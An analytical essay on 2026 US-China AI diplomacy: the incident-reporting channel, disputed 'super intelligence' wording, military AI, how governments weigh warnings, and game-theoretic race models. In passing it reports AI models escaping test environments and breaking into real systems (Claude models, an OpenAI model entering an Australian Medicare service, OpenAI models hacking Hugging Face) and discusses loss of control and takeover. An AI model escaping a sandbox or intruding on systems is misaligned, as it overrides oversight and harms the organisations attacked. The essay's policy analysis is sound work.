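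Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would start talks on AI. Before the talks began, the consultant Paul Triolo said in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

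### Two versions of the September agreement

The two countries held their first session on AI in September as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the American side. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

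Including AI in the trade talks has an advantage, because both presidents follow those talks closely and the officials meet often. But the people discussing AI that escapes human control are then mostly experts in tariffs, and either side could be tempted to exchange a safety measure for a trade concession, such as soybean purchases.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are almost the same.

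| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreed name for the technology | Both sides chose "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

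The different names matter less than they seem to, because the American term covers all AI. It is a bigger problem that both texts use the word "risks" without defining it.

The two presidents' statements around that time suggest that loss of control was not their main concern. On 24 September, Xi told Trump that their countries could together guard against "the misuse or malicious use of AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The September texts therefore show agreement on wording but provide little evidence of any stronger agreement.

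The White House's claim about the name is also doubtful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, attributes it only to the White House, and Chinese officials do not appear to have adopted the term. When Bessent spoke about the "SI" dialogue in November, China's state news agency changed it to a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). After the Shenzhen summit, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) used the Chinese term for "super intelligence" once, in summarizing Trump's remarks, and used "artificial intelligence" in summarizing Xi's.

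Xi may only have been polite about a word his host liked. The matter is small, but this is one of the few American reports of Chinese agreement that outsiders can compare with what China did next, and the result is not encouraging.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical result of the talks. Bessent has described it as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. The aim is partly to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

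If a model that a Chinese company was testing broke out of its test and into an American electricity supplier's network, American officials would see an intrusion from Chinese computers and might retaliate. A quick message from Beijing could explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion and help the supplier block it. Such a breakout is plausible, since Claude models broke into real systems in 2026 while they were supposed to be in a simulation.

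EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said which incidents would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The threshold for reporting incidents is hard to set. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed records tied to individual patients. The United States may have had no reason to tell China, since the model was American and the victim was in a third country, but the same behaviour could have affected a Chinese hospital. If governments must report every case like this, they will send many embarrassing messages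 about minor events, but reporting only disasters would lose the early warnings that might have prevented one.

Staffing matters because someone must be available at any hour who can understand a technical message and knows whom to alert. A trade official could pass the message on but probably couldn't judge it. Governments may also be slow to learn of an incident, because the developer usually has the records, and they can't use a hotline to warn each other about an incident nobody has noticed. Anthropic missed one of its four break-ins when it first searched for such cases.

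Disclosure is harder still because a government that had launched a real cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the recipient would want evidence. The best evidence might be the model's own records, which could reveal what it can do and how it got in. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder progress. Such information would be useful for comparing test methods, but it might not convince a country that a blackout it had just suffered was an accident.

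Nothing published obliges the country giving notice to shut down the model, or the country receiving it to hold back while that happens. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical failure could still be mistaken for an attack. LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, and some have compared the new channel to their 1963 hotline.

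Even an unfinished channel is evidence of what the governments believe. Let *q* be the claim that an accident involving AI could cause a crisis between them. Both announced the plan publicly, so each knows that the other takes *q* seriously enough to prepare for such a crisis, and knows that this is public. That is close to common knowledge of *q*, but it doesn't extend to *p*, the claim that superintelligence could escape human control. In the example of the oak tree, the neighbours have agreed to swap telephone numbers in case a branch comes down, though one of them may still think the trunk is sound.

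### The missing November session

Officials could have settled some of these details at the next session, but there is no known public report that it took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*). In mid-November, EconoTimes found no separate date for the dialogue. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as set for that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

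The session may still have taken place without an announcement, since the commerce ministry disclosed the September session only after it was over, at a briefing about trade. In the two texts, the governments also promised an "exchange" rather than a formal meeting, so officials might count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen. If no exchange took place by the date, the governments missed one of the few deadlines they have set themselves on AI.

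In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither item appears in China's September list or in Shi and Liu's report of the speech, which does include his remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings.

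Testing would be a good subject for a first working session. Abiri similarly suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments could exchange testing methods without handing over a model, and this would show whether they mean the same thing by "safety testing". But Bessent's agenda is what the United States wanted to discuss, and China has not publicly accepted it.

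### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This goes further than his September remark about misuse, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's view, not as something both men agreed on. In the longer Chinese version, Trump mentions super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

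American accounts describe more agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). He might have meant a treaty, the incident channel or a friendly conversation without commitments, and outsiders cannot tell which without a text. China's record includes no such rules, but it does include an agreement to write an action plan for the whole relationship, which could eventually contain some.

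Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start unless a human is involved.

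These are different promises. If a general orders an air campaign and software then picks each of its 5,000 targets, a human was involved in launching the operation, so the last version allows it. The first does not if each choice of target is a military decision. "Involved" is vague too. An officer who approves 500 targets an hour spends about seven seconds on each, and might be involved only as a formality.

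China's record of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions in either English or Chinese. Xi may have made only his general remark about human control, which the Americans then applied to weapons. Or the leaders may have discussed weapons specifically, and China may have chosen not to publish the promise, which would make it easier to abandon. The omission may also be due to the record's brevity, since it notes that the presidents discussed other international matters but doesn't list them.

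A conversation like this probably took place. Bessent would have little to gain from inventing a promise that China could deny the next day, and Xi had already affirmed a similar idea in Lima about nuclear weapons. But the White House's claim about the term "super intelligence" is a reason not to treat an American report of Chinese agreement as a commitment by China.

The understanding is therefore hard to grade. If each president heard the other accept the rule, the two men may have common knowledge of it, even though their governments have not published shared wording. Other officials, including the commanders who would have to follow the rule, can't rely on what two people remember. Someone could also believe that machines should not start wars simply because today's software makes mistakes, without believing that superintelligence could escape control.

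### Chips, trade and competing interpretations

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

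The timing of the chip restrictions supports a sceptic's view that the administration's real priority is winning, but the restrictions don't show that Washington doubts the danger of losing control of AI. An American official who feared that danger, and who thought Chinese developers were careless, might also want to keep chips from them. The controls probably do more harm at the second level of belief, because they give China a reason to think that the talk of safety is a cover for holding it back, even if the United States is sincere.

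China did not let the dispute stop the summit. On the same day as the chip restrictions, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" groups but said that the two sides were still in contact about the summit (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). Three days later, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety. Both governments may value the talks enough to protect them from other quarrels, but the talks may also have been easy to protect because they had not yet required either side to give anything up.

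The more hopeful analysts mostly make modest claims. Before the September session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters (carried by ThePrint) that both countries wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important start. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough in Washington, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

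A working channel seems worth having even if neither government ever comes to fear superintelligence, because accidents with weaker models already happen. Triolo's low expectations have held up fairly well so far. Two months after the first session, the governments had not published a shared definition of a frontier model, and according to Trump the leaders had not tried to define superintelligence.

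*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a different reason to continue, given by former American officials, which is that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it is awkward to argue in public, because a sensible Chinese official who hears that the Americans come to learn about China's vulnerabilities will say less about them. Those vulnerabilities include the safety failures that the two sides most need to discuss.

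Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce are already on the agenda, so AI may get little time. They could still improve on the outcome of the Shenzhen meeting without a long negotiation. If both governments published the same sentence about military decisions, or each named an office to answer messages on the incident channel, commanders and engineers would have something to act on.

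## Why a government may not believe the warning

Even if Washington and Beijing published the same sentence about military AI, either might still doubt that superintelligence could escape human control. Both employ capable scientists who can read the same research, so one might expect their views to converge eventually. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a related result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start with the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if each has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

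### Aumann's theorem

Suppose American officials put the chance of losing control at 40% and Chinese officials put it at 5%. If the Americans trust the Chinese to reason well from the same starting point, they should take the 5% as a sign that China has seen something reassuring, and lower their own estimate. By the same logic, the Chinese should raise theirs. Each side then learns from how far the other moved, and they keep adjusting until they agree, without either having to hand over a secret document.

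To prove this, let M be the set of situations consistent with the two sides' common knowledge. America's private information divides M into smaller groups of situations. America's probability for the danger is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, *a*, in every group, and its average over M is also *a*. China's information divides M differently, but by the same reasoning its average over M is its own number, *b*. Because the two sides share a prior, both averages are the probability of the danger given M, so *a* = *b*.

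Governments meet almost none of the conditions that would guarantee agreement. They start with different prior beliefs, so an official who expects training to hide a model's real goals will interpret a safety test differently from one who trusts training. Their estimates of the risk aren't common knowledge either. Governments rarely state a probability, and they have reason to misstate it, since the side that seems more frightened can expect to make larger concessions in a deal.

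A government also has no single estimate of the risk that another government could learn. In September 2026 Trump spoke of putting guardrails in place while insisting that the dangers would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for measures to keep AI from running out of control but said Congress would not take the lead, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). A Chinese analyst could use these statements to support almost any estimate of the probability.

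The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agreed estimate is correct, so two governments could agree on a 1% risk and both be wrong. It is more useful for explaining why a disagreement persists. If two governments still differ after long talks, they probably started from different priors, distrust each other's statements or mean different things by "the danger".

### Warnings from people with something to gain

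Governments hear about the danger largely from the companies that build AI. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks these companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his reasoning that if AI will decide the future of civilisation, the company that makes it looks like "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and valuation. Liu adds that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

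Bayes' theorem shows how much an official should discount such a warning. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alleged dangers are real, and that companies warn of 90% of the real ones and, because warnings are good for business, 60% of the others. The official hears 90 true warnings and 540 false ones. The chance that any given warning is true is therefore 90/630, or about 14%, only slightly higher than the 10% chance that the danger was real before the warning.

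Now suppose sending a warning is expensive, so companies send a false one only 10% of the time. The official hears 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, and his or her belief that a given warning is true rises to 50%.

The figures are invented, but they show that the rate of false warnings matters far more here than the rate of true ones. Even if companies warned of every real danger, the first result would rise only to 16%. Repetition doesn't help much either. Three independent warnings of the kind companies lose little by making would raise the official's estimate from 10% to 27%. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development over one September weekend, but their warnings were hardly independent, since they sell similar products and Altman and Musk were endorsing Amodei's essay.

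Showing that a speaker has a motive to give a warning does not prove that the warning is a hoax. If an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and companies would give the warning equally often whether or not it is, the official's estimate should stay at 10%. The warning should lower that estimate only if companies are more likely to give it when the danger isn't real, which would be strange behavior for a company.

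### The accusations of September 2026

The argument over motives became public after Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

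*Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper under the Communist Party, at first reported this warning as news, without attacking it. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates part of that report. The newspaper's response changed after 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for both slower development and tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models. The newspaper called the essay a Cold War script. But the same commentary, reposted by Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), also described loss of control over the technology as a problem facing all humanity, and argued that shutting China out would make it worse.

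On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The original Chinese for "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". Sputnik reported that Guo was answering a question about calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. He was probably referring to talk of a Chinese threat, though he may also have meant to dismiss talk of extinction.

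Trump was much blunter the same day. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes posts in which he claimed that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and, separately, that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and only China was happy about it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* later merged these claims into an accusation that existential fears were a plot to help China. It is unclear from Trump's words whether he thought China was behind the conspiracy or only pleased by it.

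The two governments were objecting to different parts of the same essay. Trump said a slowdown, which would reduce the United States' lead, served China. Chinese commentators objected to the chip controls, which would leave China with less computing power, and said they served the United States. Neither objection is about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, but Trump went on to deny the danger, while *Global Times* mostly did not.

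The tone softened around Xi's visit to Washington later that month. No source establishes why, but the summit is the most likely reason, since the two governments had already planned talks on AI safety and insults would have made an agreement awkward. New evidence is an unlikely reason, because on 21 September Trump was still insisting that robots would not attack people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Chinese officials had less to retract, because they had mainly criticized the source of the warning rather than its content.

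Chinese experts may remain suspicious after the quarrel ends. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) argues that political analysts in Beijing explain American executives' behavior by balance sheets and polls, and often miss how sincerely those executives hold their beliefs. When Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy, the man asked whether that was really his only reason. Someone this suspicious will put the rate of false warnings near 60%, or higher. More worryingly, Zhang finds that Chinese AI researchers, who know their American colleagues best, are starting to see little behind the warnings except hostility to China.

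### Resignations and delays as costly signals

Governments should have less reason to discount Coxon's warning than Amodei's, because Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). His stock options were two months from vesting (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), and by late November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). He may have gained some fame, but few people would trade those options for it.

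That is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he is right, because a sincere person who is mistaken would make the same sacrifice. A single resignation may also be little better as evidence than the warning in the example that required no sacrifice, because the public hears from the employee who quits and not from those who stay. If a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of quitting in alarm over a danger that isn't real, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%.

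A warning is harder to dismiss when many insiders agree with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Saying this in public hardly helps the company sell shares. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government for rules to slow development, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up equity.

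Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but if the regulation could bankrupt them, their support for it is a reason to think they are sincere. A better reason for suspicion is that rules can hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Companies also risk little by asking for regulation when the president has promised to block it.

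A company that delays its own training gives up something more definite, because competitors can use the time to catch up. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. The delay is evidence that the danger is real, but probably modest evidence. A company that didn't believe in the danger might also delay, to fix its security or to win credit with regulators, and outsiders can't see what schedule it would otherwise have kept. If a company would delay 30% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, an official who had put the chance of real danger at 10% should raise it to 25%.

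A Chinese official might be less persuaded. Chen notes that Amodei has said democracies should slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead over China, so a six-week delay may look like time Anthropic could spare. A longer delay, or one that outsiders could check, would be more persuasive. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, reports that Altman suspended OpenAI's stock market listing in September. That fits badly with the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch to investors, although companies postpone listings for many reasons.

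### A danger with no past case

To accept a warning about superintelligence, officials must believe in something that has never happened. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an essay by a Tsinghua University researcher, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout scientists can measure, and with climate change, which has measurable indicators. The essay calls AI a "blank canvas" by comparison. An official who has heard many failed predictions of doom might reasonably consider this one unlikely at first.

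But the lack of a past catastrophe is no reason to lower that prior further. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it would have killed nobody by now whether or not it is dangerous. Officials can learn more by checking forecasts about the near future. After OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Governments should trust his forecasts less if nothing close to that is possible by September 2027, and more if a swarm does cause damage on that scale.

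Measurements may not convince a government, either. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that Trump compared fears of an AI takeover to climate change warnings, which he rejects despite the scientific evidence.

### Evidence that companies keep secret

AI companies hold some of the best evidence and have a legitimate reason to keep it from competitors, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. But a suspicious reader will find it hard to tell a warning based on secret evidence from one with no evidence behind it.

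Part of the case for international scientific panels comes from Aumann's theorem. A listener who trusts the person reporting a conclusion can be persuaded without seeing the evidence behind it, which suggests that a panel would be a better remedy than a confidential briefing for one government.

Companies can also publish information that embarrasses them. In early September, Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins by its models, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Chen presented both in *Global Times* as signs that advanced AI can exceed its developers' limits, even though the same article complained of fearmongering over China. The break-ins are more convincing, because a company's claim that its product is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising.

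### Industry influence

Companies that profit from AI also tell governments not to worry. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to AI developers, and has called the risks overblown. When Trump telephoned him on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, Huang put the president on speakerphone to tell thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

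Sacks has a point that campaigners have money and political aims. But the reassurance deserves as much scepticism as the warnings, because chip companies stand to lose if governments take the danger seriously. Shares slipped that Monday at the prospect of slower data-centre construction. If a chip seller would call the risk overblown 95% of the time when it is overblown and 80% of the time when it is serious, hearing the seller say so should lower an official's belief that the risk is serious only from 10% to about 9%.

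But officials may not apply the discount evenly. Basu observes that technology executives compete for Trump's ear, and that the AI boom offers him rising share prices, new factories and a race he believes America is winning. A government can reduce this bias by employing experts who own no AI shares and letting them examine the models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, but only if it listens to them.

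### Different political priorities

Governments also notice the dangers that matter to their politics. Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. In this account, the United States emphasises existential risk from frontier models because that makes Silicon Valley indispensable, Europe stresses ethics because it is good at regulation, and China calls AI safety a global public good because it wants a larger say.

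There is some truth in this, but the part about the United States is out of date. The country supposedly gains most from talk of existential risk, yet a year after Dong wrote, President Trump was calling it a hoax. Domestic politics explains his position better. Less than two months before the midterm elections, he accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and Basu notes that he listed it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. A Republican official who takes the danger seriously therefore risks looking disloyal.

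China's priorities also distort its view of the risk. Puel argues that the Communist Party worries most about losing political control. Officials with that concern may spend more time on chatbots that spread dissent than on models that deceive their developers.

Dong replies that governments should stop looking for one definition of AI risk and let different approaches compete and learn from each other. That could work well for biased hiring software, where a country that chooses badly mostly harms itself, but it works less well for superintelligence, because one country's mistake could kill people everywhere. Still, governments don't need identical priorities to believe in the same danger. The Communist Party fears losing control, so it has its own reason to worry about AI that nobody can control. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, but that would do little good if an American system stopped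 following American orders.

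## Why governments may race even if they believe the warning

A government can believe that superintelligence might escape human control and still try to build it, because stopping does little good if a rival carries on. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the label. Whether the label fits depends on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone, and a government that believes the warning expects to gain less.

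### A race between two governments

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race. Higher numbers are better for the government making the choice.

| Outcome | Payoff if it doubts the danger | Payoff if it believes in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

A government that doubts the danger should always race. It gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Two doubters therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

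For a government that believes in the danger, racing alone is worth only 3, because a lead is less valuable if the system that provides it might escape. The government prefers to hold back if its rival does, but it still prefers to race if its rival races. If *q* is the probability it gives to the rival holding back, then holding back is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. These are equal when *q* is two-thirds, so even a government that fully accepts the warning should still race if it thinks there is only a 60% chance that its rival will hold back.

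If only one government believes the warning, both still race. The doubter races, which leaves the believer with 2 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so it races too. A Chinese official who was sure the danger was real, but thought Trump meant it when he called it a hoax, would have had a reason to recommend racing.

If both governments believe the warning, they could both hold back or both race. Both outcomes are stable, because neither government can do better by changing course alone. This is a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma, and believing the warning doesn't make either government trust the other to hold back. Suppose both believe it, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other does. A government that doubted the warning would race, so each puts the chance that the other will hold back at 50% at most. That is too low for either to hold back, so both race.

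Learning that the other side believes the warning may not be enough to stop a government from racing either. The United States might be 90% sure that China fears superintelligence. But if it suspects that China still thinks Trump meant his "hoax" remark, it should expect China to race out of caution.

### Messages that may get lost

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to give a disturbing answer to the question of how much reassurance would be enough. With the payoffs above, the game works as follows.

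In a simplified example, there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and only the United States finds out whether it is. If it is real, an American computer automatically sends China a warning. A Chinese computer automatically confirms receipt, the American one confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent and received. If there is no danger, a government that races alone gets a payoff of 5, and the United States races.

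If China receives nothing, it should be about 99% sure that there was no danger and that the United States is racing, so it races too.

Now suppose the United States sends its warning and hears nothing back. Either the warning got lost, which had a 1% chance, or the warning arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The United States should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that China never got the warning and is racing. It will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that China will too, so it races.

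If China receives the warning but gets no reply to its confirmation, it faces the same odds. Its confirmation probably got lost, in which case the United States is racing, so China races too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. The computers would exchange about 100 messages on average, and by then each government would know that the danger is real and that the other knows it, but both would still race because they never reach common knowledge of the danger.

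*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, found that this conclusion still holds when the timing is more realistic. It also applies when more than two players hold public meetings, as long as they never all meet together.

Real officials would surely stop worrying long before the hundredth confirmation. The argument requires each government to be certain that the other will reason through every step without error. The argument also depends on the payoffs. If each government needed to be only 40% sure of the other's restraint, the United States could hold back even after an unanswered warning, and both could safely hold back whenever the warning got through.

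Delivering the news differently also helps. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If the mediator's message reaches each government 99% of the time, a government that receives it can be 99% sure that the other did too. That is well above two-thirds, so both can hold back.

### The security dilemma

Governments can also end up in a race by taking measures they intend as purely defensive. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If the United States trains a model to find weaknesses in its own power grid, the same model could find weaknesses in China's. China might then build one too, and American officials would take that as confirmation of their fears.

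Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. In the example, if a government could still defend itself after holding back alone, its payoff would rise from 0 to 1, and it would need to be only 50% sure of its rival's restraint. If it expected the rival to dominate it forever, the payoff would fall to −4, and it would need to be 86% sure. Fear of domination can therefore outweigh fear of losing control, even in a government that takes both seriously.

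The dilemma is also milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations, such as fortresses, look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same data centre can train a medical model and later a cyberweapon.

### Whether anyone could win

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. Supporters of a race assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even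 if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own elected government.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more specific about the first danger, arguing that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each government does best to hold back if its rival does too. Their payoffs, on the reading that fits their argument, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and *q* + 1 for racing, so a government should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is more than one in nine. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the stakes, even quite unreliable inspections would give a government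 enough confidence to hold back.

These numbers are illustrative, and a government might reasonably choose others. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, so even a government that fears losing control may need assurance about its rivals before it holds back.

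Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If several countries could keep up with one another, winning would matter less and rivals would have less reason to attack. That would weaken both the case for racing and part of Katzke and Futerman's case against it.

### Whether a greater danger would stop the race

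Recent models differ on whether governments would stop racing once they thought the potential catastrophe was bad enough, mainly because the models use different assumptions about what the rival is doing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a benefit *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

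Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and a coordination game if it is less than *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 3, both can hold back, provided each is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If *c* is 20, each needs to be only 10% sure.

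This suggests that convincing governments of a greater danger would make restraint easier. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, which is not true of the United States and China. They conclude that cooperation would require common knowledge of the risks and a way to check that each side complies.

Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that even serious accidents would not stop a race already under way. In the example with *A* at 10, a country whose rival is certain to accelerate can expect 6 − *c* by accelerating and 4 − *c* by holding back. Accelerating is better by 2 whatever the value of *c*, because the country faces the same catastrophe either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The conclusion about accidents may be too pessimistic, since an accident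 that both governments witnessed could make each expect the other to slow down.

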